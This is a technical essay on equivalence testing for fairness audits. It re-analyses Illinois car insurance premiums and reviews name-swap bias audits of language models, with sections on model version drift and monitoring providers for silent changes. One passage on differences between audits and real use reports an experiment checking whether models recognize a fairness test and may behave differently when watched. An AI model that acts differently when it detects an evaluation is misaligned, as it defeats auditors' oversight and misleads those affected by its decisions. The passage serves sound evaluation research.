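Firms update models often, and if a firm certifies each version only against the one before, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each new version adds 0.5 points to the "male" score, and the tolerance for a change is 1 point. With enough pairs, every version correctly passes, because each change is within the tolerance. After ten versions, the model gives men 5 extra points. Under the tolerance in *Auditing a Moving Target*, five consecutive annual changes just under 0.20 standard deviations could add up to almost a full standard deviation.

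Generic drugs avoid this drift because researchers compare each one with the original. Two generics at opposite ends of the allowed range, 0.8 to 1.25 times the original, could still differ by a factor of 1.25/0.8, or about 1.56, but this maximum does not grow as more generics are added. If each generic only had to match the previous one, and each delivered 90% as much drug as the one before, the tenth would deliver about 35% as much as the original.

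The ideal paired difference is zero, so an auditor can prevent the drift by testing every version against that fixed reference. If only comparisons between versions are possible, the auditor can compare each version with the same archived one, or divide the tolerance among the planned updates. Keeping ten updates within 1 point in total allows 0.1 points for each, and each test then needs about 100 times as many pairs as it would with a 1-point tolerance.

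Even one update can change many decisions while barely moving the average. When Zhang and Yang replaced Google's Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge, the average score on their main pool of proposals shifted by only 0.11 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. But 39% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, although ordinary randomness in the scoring may explain part of that. With two versions of Mistral-Small, the figure was 59%, and the newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. An auditor who cares about which people a model selects should set a tolerance on the share of selections that change, and measure that share against a fixed version.

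## An equivalence audit of 34 car insurers

Huang and Hooker tried their three-verdict protocol on real premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for the same driver in 923 zip codes. Every insurer failed. In zip codes where most residents are not white, annual premiums were $34 to $158 higher than in mostly white zip codes with similar claims costs.

The audit measures group disparity, not reliance on race as an input. The quotes have no race field that could be changed to test for reliance, and Insurance Journal (2017) reported the industry's position that insurers never ask about race. Only the address changes from quote to quote, so the audit tests whether the way each insurer prices by location raises prices in minority areas. A failing result therefore does not show that an insurer used race.

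### The quotes and the regression

The data come from a 2017 investigation by the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes the driver as a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Each quote is for a year of liability insurance, which pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property. There is one quote from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 zip codes, or 31,382 in total.

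Huang and Hooker measure risk by the average claims payout per insured car in each zip code from 2012 to 2014, across all insurers. They define minority areas as the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents are not white. The mean premium is 35.5% higher in those areas than elsewhere ($482 compared with $356), but average payouts are only 11.6% higher.

For each insurer separately, they fit the regression

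log(premium) = constant + β × (minority area) + γ × log(state risk) + ψ × (Chicago) + residual.

The variables "minority area" and "Chicago" are each 1 or 0. e^β is the ratio of prices in minority areas to prices in other areas with the same state risk and on the same side of the Chicago boundary. Garrison, a USAA subsidiary, has the smallest gap. Its β is 0.087, so the ratio is 1.091 and the gap is $34 at the overall mean premium of $370. Metropolitan Property & Casualty has the largest gap, $158, with a β of 0.356 and a ratio of 1.427.

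A single β assumes that the percentage gap is the same everywhere. Chicago makes this doubtful, because Illinois has required each insurer since 1972 to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017), which tested the Illinois quotes earlier, left Chicago out for this reason. ProPublica analyzed the city separately, comparing only higher-risk zip codes. Allstate Indemnity charged 42% more in minority areas outside Chicago but only 1.5% more inside it. Huang and Hooker's 37% estimate for the same company averages over these two very different markets.

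### How the tolerance decides the verdict

To pass, an insurer needed an interval for the price ratio that lay between 0.80 and 1.25 (β within ±0.223) and a dollar gap below $18.51, which is 5% of the mean premium.

The second limit makes the first redundant. Huang and Hooker convert every β to dollars at the same mean premium, so the $18.51 limit amounts to a 5% limit on the price ratio. An insurer meets it only if β is below about 0.049, and any such estimate is far inside the ratio band.

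Garrison's published interval for β runs from 0.074 to 0.100. Garrison would pass comfortably on the ratio alone, but fails because its $34 gap exceeds $18.51. In Huang and Hooker's table, 17 of the 34 intervals lie inside the band, eight contain its upper boundary of 0.223, and nine lie entirely above it. This contradicts their remark that none of the intervals approaches that boundary.

The published intervals are also labeled as 90% intervals, but they are actually 80% intervals, because they extend only about 1.28 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Garrison's recalculated 90% interval is about 0.070 to 0.104, or $27 to $40. The table below applies the three verdicts to 90% intervals, recalculated from the published figures, at four possible tolerances.

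| Largest price gap allowed | Pass | Insufficient Information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the $18.51 limit) | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| 20% | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| 25% (the 0.80 ratio) | 17 | 8 | 9 |

With the same prices and regression, half of the insurers pass at the loosest tolerance and none pass at the strictest. The finding that all 34 exceed a 5% limit is sound, since even the smallest gap is clearly above it. But the 34 results are not independent, because the companies belong to 15 groups and some charge almost identical prices. State Farm's two companies, for instance, have the same estimated gap and interval.

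As written, the rule compares only the estimated dollar gap, not the whole interval, with $18.51. In a closer case, an insurer with an estimated gap of $18 could therefore pass even if its interval extended to $30. To keep the 5% cap on false passes, the auditor would have to compare the whole interval with both limits.

### The Colorado draft and the burden of proof

The 5% figure comes from Colorado's draft test for life insurance underwriting. The state published the draft in September 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Under the draft, Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, insurers estimate each customer's race from their name and address, then regress the premium rate on race. If the difference in rates between races is not significant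 at the 5% level, "no further testing is required". If it is significant, the insurer checks whether it is at least 5% of the average rate.

Like any test of the point null, the first step can miss a large gap when there is too little data, so a small insurer with a 20% gap could stop there. Huang and Hooker keep the draft's 5% threshold but replace the significance test with an equivalence test. They also attribute the 0.80 ratio to Colorado at one point, although the draft does not contain it. Colorado had still not adopted quantitative testing rules when ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* described the insurers' reporting duties.

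The change puts the burden of proof on the insurer. *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), a companion paper for actuaries, calls the usual test "innocent until proven guilty" and the equivalence test "guilty until proven innocent". Huang and Hooker think the firm should carry the burden because it controls the pricing system. But they recommend treating the audit as a diagnosis, so that a failure leads to further investigation and not directly to a penalty. That limit is sensible here because an insurer with an inconclusive result cannot create more minority zip codes, but it can supply its own claims records, which outside auditors do not have.

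### Standard errors for a price with no randomness

The ordinary standard error in a regression assumes that each price is a straight-line prediction plus random noise that is equally variable everywhere. An insurer's quote is deterministic, so the residual is only the gap between the insurer's pricing formula and the auditor's simple regression. This gap can be much larger in some areas than in others.

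The coefficients still depend on which zip codes are in the sample. If a price is exactly the square of the risk, a straight line fitted to low-risk areas is flatter than one fitted to high-risk areas, so the slope changes from sample to sample even though nothing about the prices is random. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) analyzes this effect and shows that the ordinary standard error can be too small or too large by any factor.

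Huang and Hooker use the "sandwich" formula instead:

variance of the coefficients = (XᵀX)⁻¹ × (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) × (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Here xᵢ is the list of regression inputs for zip code i, X is the table of these lists, and rᵢ is the zip code's residual. The middle term uses each zip code's own squared residual, whereas the ordinary formula uses the same average for all of them. The audit uses a version called HC3, which also enlarges the residuals of zip codes with unusual inputs, because a regression tends to fit such points too closely.

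The ordinary standard error can be too small or too large, as a simplified case with no control variables shows. Most of the uncertainty in β comes from the 104 minority areas, but the ordinary standard error uses the average residual variance, which depends mostly on the other 819 zip codes. The correct standard error is about 1.65 times the ordinary one if the residuals' standard deviation is twice as large in minority areas as elsewhere, and about 0.60 times if it is half as large.

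The actual ratios ranged from 0.685 for Trumbull to 1.775 for Economy Preferred, and for 14 insurers the two standard errors differed by more than 15%. Buja and colleagues found a similar range, 0.58 to 1.84, in a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. In Illinois, the correction changes none of the verdicts. With ordinary standard errors, all 34 insurers still fail the 5% limit, and the split under the 0.80 ratio is still 17, 8 and 9. The correction would matter for an insurer close to a limit.

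### The proxy test

The main test does not explain why an insurer's prices are higher in minority areas. Huang and Hooker's second test looks for a proxy by fitting two regressions. The first predicts the price from the suspected proxy and the other factors, and the second adds the minority flag. If adding the flag changes the suspected proxy's coefficient, then that coefficient included some of the price difference between minority areas and others in the first regression.

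The suspected proxy in this audit is state risk, the only candidate in the public data. This choice is awkward because the main test uses state risk as a legitimate reason for prices to differ. State risk is also an average that the auditors obtained from the state, and none of these insurers is known to use it.

To judge whether a shift is larger than chance would produce, the auditor needs its variance. If φ̂ is the coefficient without the minority flag and φ̂′ the coefficient with it, then

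Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′).

Huang and Hooker say that standard practice treats the two estimates as independent and omits the last term, the covariance. But both regressions use the same prices in the same zip codes, so their estimates rise and fall together, and most of the variation cancels in the difference. For Metropolitan Property & Casualty, including the covariance cut the standard error from 0.0245 to 0.0021 and raised the z-value from 1.34 to 15.73. On average, the standard error fell by 92%, and the number of insurers with a significant shift rose from zero to 34.

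The independence assumption is clearly wrong, but the replacement formula is also flawed, because its covariance terms use the price itself where the sandwich formula uses the residual. Quoting premiums in cents instead of dollars would add the same constant to every log price, which would change the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients on risk but not the coefficients themselves. The shifts may still be significant under a better formula, but z-values as high as 15.73 are not reliable.

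Huang and Hooker flag an insurer if the shift is significant and also exceeds 10% of the original coefficient. Sixteen insurers meet both conditions, including Allstate Indemnity, Geico General and USAA Casualty. (Two passages in the paper give the number as 17, but the list of names and the full results give 16.)

The flags say little that the main test had not already shown. By a standard identity for regressions,

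φ̂ − φ̂′ = β̂ × δ̂,

where δ̂ is the slope on log state risk when the auditor uses it, along with the Chicago indicator, to predict the minority flag. This slope depends only on the zip codes, so it is the same for every insurer, and the published results imply a value of about 0.092. Each insurer's shift is therefore about 9% of the gap β̂ that the main test had already measured.

What separates the flagged insurers from the rest is partly the number that Huang and Hooker divide by:

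| | Price gap in minority areas | Original coefficient on state risk | Relative shift | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAA Casualty | 9.5% | about 0.07 | 11.5% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | 24.8% | about 0.28 | 7.4% | No |

State Farm's gap is more than twice as large, but its prices rise much more steeply with state risk, so the shift is a smaller share of the coefficient.

This part of the audit is not an equivalence test, so the absence of a flag does not show that an insurer's shift is negligible. The 18 unflagged insurers had estimated shifts of 6.6% to 9.7%, and no test showed that any of the true shifts was below 10%. The companion paper proposes a stricter rule, which flags a variable only if the whole interval for the shift lies above a minimum such as 5%. This rule tests a norm-bounded null, so it still cannot show that a shift is negligible. The Colorado draft, by contrast,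 treats any difference between the two coefficients as unfair discrimination, so nearly every variable would fail.

### Is state risk a fair control?

The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's analysis when it appeared, and its main objection also applies to the regression. In Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), James Lynch, chief actuary of the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute, wrote that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers. In his example, frequent drivers cost $200 a year to insure and infrequent drivers cost $100, wherever they live. Everyone in a minority zip code drives infrequently, and everyone in another zip code drives frequently. An insurer that charges a frequent driver $200 in both places would seem to charge twice the risk in the minority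 zip code, because the average loss there is $100.

Controlling for state risk does not remove this problem. If residents of minority areas drive less than other people, average payouts understate what the teacher in the Camry would cost to insure there, and β includes the difference. If they drive more, the error is in the opposite direction.

In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had found consistent results for more than 40 driver profiles. This shows that the pattern is not limited to the teacher profile, but each profile's premium is still compared with the average losses of all drivers. Their stronger point is that insurers criticized them for not using company-specific losses but kept those figures private.

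ProPublica found only one insurer's own losses, in a California filing by Nationwide. Their correlation with the state's figures was only 0.43, though the companion paper gives it as 0.96. When ProPublica used Nationwide's losses instead of the state's, the price disparity for one Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. So better data does not necessarily shrink the disparity, but one company's result in California cannot establish whether it would in Illinois.

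*Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) presents industry figures that appear to be the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims. Outside Chicago, this share was 57.2% in minority areas and 58.5% in other areas. In Chicago, it was 55.0% in minority areas and 53.8% in other areas. If everyone in minority areas outside Chicago paid 25% too much for their risk, the share there would be about 47%. The figures therefore make a large overcharge across all drivers unlikely, but they are compatible with a large overcharge by particular companies, or for careful drivers with excellent credit, whom the audit's single profile represents.

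Huang and Hooker acknowledge most of these limits. They note that approved pricing factors missing from the two controls might explain part of a gap, and that the payouts are several years older than the prices. They present the data as an illustration of the method, not as a judgment on any insurer. The prices are now nine years old. Location still has a large effect on prices in Illinois. A study for the secretary of state found that drivers in some zip codes can pay more than 2.5 times as much as otherwise identical drivers elsewhere (Northern Public Radio's *Car insurance premium inequities are driven by age, credit and ZIP code* (2026)), but that is not a comparison by race.

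### What are the zip codes a sample of?

The sandwich formula assumes that the auditor drew the zip codes independently and at random from a larger population, but nobody drew them that way. ProPublica had quotes for 1,413 Illinois zip codes and analyzed those with average payouts between $50 and $300. The 923 zip codes in the audit have payouts from $52 to $298 and appear to be the ones that passed that filter.

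If the claim concerns only those 923 places, the intervals are unnecessary. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, point out that a descriptive difference is known with certainty once the data cover the whole population, so its standard error should be zero. Garrison's gap under this regression would then be exactly the 9.1% the auditors calculated. All 34 insurers would still exceed the 5% limit, but under the 0.80 ratio all eight inconclusive insurers would pass, including State Farm's two companies, whose price ratio of 1.248 is just below the limit of 1.25.

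The intervals are probably too narrow for claims about a wider population, such as future prices or other places. Insurers often set prices for whole territories, so neighboring zip codes are not independent evidence. In Chicago, the law makes part of the premium identical across all 49 zip codes.

A causal claim about what an insurer would charge if an area's residents were different is uncertain even with complete data. Abadie and colleagues show that this uncertainty remains because we observe each area's price under only one of the two conditions. Their standard errors for such claims rely on something like random assignment, and no such process decides where people live.

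The regression also gives every zip code equal weight, whether it has a few hundred drivers or tens of thousands. The average gap across zip codes can therefore differ from the average gap that drivers pay. An insurer could calculate the average across drivers from its own policies, controlling for all its pricing factors.

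## Auditing language models with equivalence tests

A request to a language model has no race field to switch, so an auditor has to put the protected feature into the words of the request. In a name-swap audit, the auditor submits the same application several times and changes only the name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés and human employers. The auditor can then subtract the model's output under one name from its output under another and run TOST on the average of these paired differences.

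### What a name swap measures

A name-swap audit measures reliance on names, which the auditor then interprets as reliance on race or sex. This interpretation requires several names for each group, because an auditor who uses only one can mistake that name's effect for an effect of race or sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate patients' pain from written cases that differed only in the patient's identity. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The study used two names for white men, and almost all of the gap came from one of them. On a scale of 0 to 10, the other groups averaged 0.133 points more than "Greg Baker" but only 0.010 points more than "Todd Walsh".

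A name alone is also a weak signal of identity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave 2,484 résumés a fuller identity, with a name, a title such as "Mr." or "Mrs.", pronouns, and stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models, most of them now old, each estimated salaries in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

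A name swap would have revealed only part of that gap. In a follow-up on 300 résumés with four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Whether a model's response to the word "decisive" counts as reliance on sex depends on how the auditor treats proxies, but a certificate based on names alone does not cover it.

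An audit's result can also depend on which cue signals the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". Young and Matthews, summarizing its 14.8 million prompts, report that different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. A certificate should therefore name the cue as well as the group.

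### Thirty-six comparisons with no significant difference

Earlier audits of language models disagree about the direction of bias, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026) suggests in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of the question could explain this disagreement. Fourteen models judged requests for financial aid. They favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side.

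In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each domain had 12 applications, and each application appeared under 40 names, five for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications four at a time. The study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with white names, and female names with male names. It made these four comparisons for every combination of format and domain, 36 in total.

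None of the 36 differences was significant after a correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that the differences are small, because the correction makes it harder for any difference to reach significance. In lending, for example, Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher than white names, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074. The uncorrected p-value for that difference would be about 0.002, but the only significant result among 36 tests would need a p-value below about 0.0014.

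The useful evidence comes from the equivalence tests, for which Vohra and Ravikiran set the tolerances at two effects that Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The table compares Black names with white names. Each bound is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran reported the bounds for hiring, and the others follow from their published standard errors and intervals.

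| Outcome | Bound | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.084 points | 0.090 | Pass |
| Rating, lending | about 0.07 points | 0.090 | Pass |
| Rating, triage | about 0.02 points | 0.090 | Pass |
| Ranking, hiring, first sample | 0.174 positions | 0.067 | Inconclusive |
| Ranking, hiring, enlarged sample | 0.052 positions | 0.067 | Pass |
| Ranking, lending | at least 0.08 positions | 0.067 | Inconclusive |
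| Ranking, triage | at least 0.14 positions | 0.067 | Inconclusive |

The hiring ratings pass narrowly. Their 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092, so they would have been inconclusive under a rule that capped false passes at 2.5%. The interval also lies just above zero, which suggests a small advantage for Black names.

The lending and triage rankings could not have passed, because their 90% intervals would have extended beyond the tolerance even if the observed difference had been zero. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the same weakness in terms of power. The smallest effects these two tests had an 80% chance of detecting were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. The tests therefore neither show nor rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions in lending or triage.

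The first hiring sample was also too imprecise for any model to pass, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of four applications to the original 150. Adding data after an inconclusive result normally gives a bad model a second chance to pass. Here the first sample gave it no chance, so the risk of passing a bad model stayed at or below 5%.

### Published effects as tolerances

A tolerance taken from an earlier study can be used to test whether an effect that large also occurs elsewhere, but not whether a smaller effect is harmless. The hiring ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If scores followed a bell curve with that spread and an employer shortlisted the top half of applicants, a shift of 0.084 points would change about 2.5 decisions in 100.

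The yes-or-no decisions are easier to interpret. The models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. An average gap of more than about half a point is therefore unlikely for these models and applications. The 12 applications per domain provide little evidence about whether gains for some cancel losses for others.

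A further complication with the ranking tolerance is that Lukk found the penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian names and no ranking penalty for Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran's enlarged hiring test compared Black names with white ones. The hiring test shows that Black applicants did not face a penalty as large as the one Asian applicants faced in the aid requests, but it sets no bound on the penalty for Asian applicants in hiring.

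Young and Matthews based their tolerance on a measure of harm instead. Patients with chronic pain notice a change of about two points on the 0-to-10 scale, so the researchers set the tolerance at half of that, one point. They call this generous for a question about bias, and also report stricter tolerances. Their main analysis used 50 cases written by a clinician and 17 configurations, each a model with particular settings. They compared seven identities with a white man, both by name and by explicit label, which gave 238 comparisons for each outcome.

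| Outcome | Looser tolerance | Stricter tolerance | Smallest tolerance that all 238 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 pass at 0.5 points | 237 pass at 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 pass at 10 percentage points | 170 pass at 5 | 16.3 |
| High dose recommended | 222 pass at 10 percentage points | 118 pass at 5 | 15.7 |

The pain ratings are close to identical, but the evidence on treatment decisions is much less certain. For nine of the comparisons, the data do not rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in opioid offers, which would matter to patients. An auditor who certified only the ratings would have chosen the outcome on which the model could most easily pass.

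Six differences were significant after correction within a configuration. All six favored Black patients and occurred when the case stated the patient's race. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.173 points, for Black women under Reflection AI's model Beam. This difference is statistically significant but negligible under the one-point tolerance.

### Could the audit have found an effect?

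A model can pass an equivalence test because the measured outcome hardly responds to anything. In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) audited two versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They compared how strongly CLIP associated words such as "masterpiece" with 534 works by men and 209 works by women in the Metropolitan Museum's collection. The comparison measures a group disparity, since the men's and women's works differ. The difference in scores passed TOST at a tolerance of 0.30 standard deviations, but the researchers declined to call the model fair because the artist's gender, the medium, the century and the shape of the image together explained less than 2% of the variation in the scores. They concluded that the score was too crude to reveal much about how the model values art.

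One safeguard is to plant a disparity of known size and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted effects, so the analysis does not simply erase differences. However, it reliably detects only the two largest planted effects, and the dispute is about effects below 0.10. The claim about small effects therefore depends on the equivalence tests.

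Planting an effect in the rankings also tests only the statistics. It cannot show whether the models detected the names or associated them with race, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure either. An auditor can check part of this by changing something in the application that should affect the output. In Young and Matthews' audit, the clinical case explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings, so the ratings clearly depended on the content.

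In the opioid decisions, nine of the 17 configurations offered the white male patient an opioid in at least 95% of responses. No other group could receive offers much more often than that, even if the model favored it. Comparisons near this ceiling were also more likely to pass. Of these, 3 of 126 failed to show equivalence within 10 percentage points, compared with 6 of 112 elsewhere. An audit can avoid this problem by including borderline cases, where a model could plausibly decide either way.

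### Differences between the audit and real use

A certificate covers only the question format the auditor used, and an employer may use a different one. Lukk's results suggested that changing the format could reverse the direction of bias. In Vohra and Ravikiran's main test for such a reversal in hiring, the difference between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. They also allowed the models to rank applications equally, whereas Lukk's audit forced a strict order, which may explain part of the reversal Lukk found.

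Companies increasingly use models in automated workflows, where the model records its decision by calling a function instead of writing an answer. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the shortlisting test this way, the gap was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. They conclude that function calls change nothing, but the result is better classed as inconclusive, because the interval is several times wider than the one for written answers and includes gaps of more than 4 points.

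Being listed first also raised an application's ranking by 0.11 positions, more than the 0.067 tolerance. Vohra and Ravikiran's design put each group in each position equally often, so this effect cancelled out of their comparisons of names. It would not cancel for an employer whose ordering of applicants is related to race or sex, though the resulting gap would usually be small. If one group came first 30 percentage points more often than another, its advantage would average about 0.03 positions.

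A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version the model chose from five options, including a test of fairness, and in the other it answered in its own words.

| Four applications ranked together | Model picks "fairness test" from a list | Model describes a fairness test unprompted | Model ranks all four equally |
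|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different, with names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different, with names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The list of options inflates the figures. The models picked "fairness test" 74% of the time in the last row, even though the names there do not vary by race or sex. The unprompted answers suggest that the models recognize a comparison when the applications are identical but seldom when they vary. Both measures record only what a model answers when asked afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its ranking.

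Identical applications are useless for certification in either case. If a model always ranks all four equally, every paired difference is zero and the model passes at any tolerance. But employers almost never compare four identical applications, so the result does not carry over to real hiring. The ties may not even be caused by recognition, because equal ranks are a sensible answer to identical text. Lukk found a less extreme version of the same pattern when models divided $10,000 among several people. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests differed only in the name, and $121 when they also described different situations.

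The remedy is to use varied applications and pair each one equally often with each group. This balance is easy to get wrong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had accidentally paired them with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

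Model settings also affect the results. In Young and Matthews' audit, the share of responses giving the white male patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Asking DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to reason before answering made it offer opioids about 9 to 13 percentage points less often. In name-based cases, reasoning also lowered the pain ratings of Black men, relative to white men, by 0.213 points, which is almost as large as the audit's strictest tolerance. A certificate for a model tested without reasoning therefore does not cover its use with reasoning.

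### Randomness that the error bars leave out

Vohra and Ravikiran ran the models at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most probable continuation every time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that outputs can still vary because a provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may run successive requests on different hardware. Two of the five services in the name-swap audit also added randomness that the researchers could not switch off.

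If this noise is independent from one request to the next, it adds to the scatter in the data, so the standard error already includes it. But a disturbance shared by a whole run shifts all the results together and can't be detected from that run alone. Vohra and Ravikiran state that their equivalence bounds leave out this run-to-run variation.

For the hiring ratings, their narrowest pass, a run-to-run standard deviation of only about 0.013 points in the average difference would push the bound up to the tolerance. For the enlarged hiring ranking, the corresponding figure is about 0.024 positions. An auditor can estimate this variation by repeating the whole audit on several days. This is separate from repeating each query, which removes noise from the root mean square.

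For each configuration, Young and Matthews measured how often the answer to an identical prompt changed with a new random seed, and how often it changed when both the seed and the patient's identity were different. Across 102 combinations of configuration, cue and outcome, changing the identity raised the rate by a median of 0.5 percentage points, and by at most 4.2. Without the seed-only baseline, an auditor might have attributed ordinary randomness to race or sex.

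### How long a certificate lasts

Even a sound certificate can become false when the provider changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* tracked models from five providers over 13 months, using 248,400 calls. The models acted as venture capitalists and decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier and by the same route a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service the audit used.

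GPT-4.1 behaved differently in 2026 than in 2025, although the prompts were identical to the byte. A joint test of nine effects rejected the hypothesis that none had changed (p = 0.005). The largest change was for French names, which in 2025 attracted more money than white American names by 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.38). In 2026 the difference was zero (interval −0.09 to 0.09). An auditor who used these intervals with a tolerance of 0.20 would have failed the model in 2025 and passed it in 2026.

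Those intervals treat the founder names as fixed. If the names count as a sample, only the joint test shows a change. The table gives the figures behind the five equivalence tests that passed at 0.20 and the four that did not:

| Effect on investment | 2025 | 2026 | Change shown to be below 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | Yes |
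| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | Yes |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | Yes |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | No |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | No |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | No |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | No |

With a tolerance of 0.10, none of the nine effects passes. The effect for female founders comes closest, with a p-value of 0.073. Neither tolerance was part of the original plan, and the stricter one requires more precision than six names per group can provide.

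Passing such a test supports only a weaker version of the old certificate. If one audit showed that an effect was below 0.20 and a later test shows that it changed by less than 0.20, together they show only that the effect is now below 0.40. The chance that at least one of the two conclusions is wrong can also reach 10%. An auditor who wants to keep the original tolerance has to measure the effect itself again.

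A year may be far too long to wait. The audit repeated its September 2026 tests five weeks later, with the same code and settings. GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, but the advantage Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave graduates of elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. With only one repeat per model, the data cannot show whether Anthropic changed something or Claude varies that much from run to run. The distinction hardly matters for a certificate, because the error bars from a single run were too narrow in either case.

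A bias can also move to an outcome that the certificate does not cover. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's older model gave graduates of elite universities about €30,400 more than other founders, and its successor gave them about €9,400 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders who received any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would miss this increase and report an improvement.

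New York City's hiring law accepts a bias audit for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* compares this with the notice providers promise before retiring a generally available model, which ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three. None of the providers' contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. In October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, and announced this in a changelog, not in the model's responses.

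A fixed expiry date therefore suits these models poorly. It makes more sense to date the certificate, record the exact model version, settings and prompt, and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a change. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers has more control, because nobody else can replace the model or alter its settings.

Unannounced changes require monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first piece of its reply. They test whether the average probabilities differ between two dates. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. They monitored 189 services for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined monitoring,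 or slightly more than one per service per year. The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large marketplace did.

This monitoring tests the point null that the model has not changed at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the same null. A point null is a poor basis for a certificate, but it suits an alarm, which should respond to small changes. An alarm is only a signal to run the equivalence test again, because it does not show that the model has become less fair. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is unchanged.

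### Audits with fewer queries

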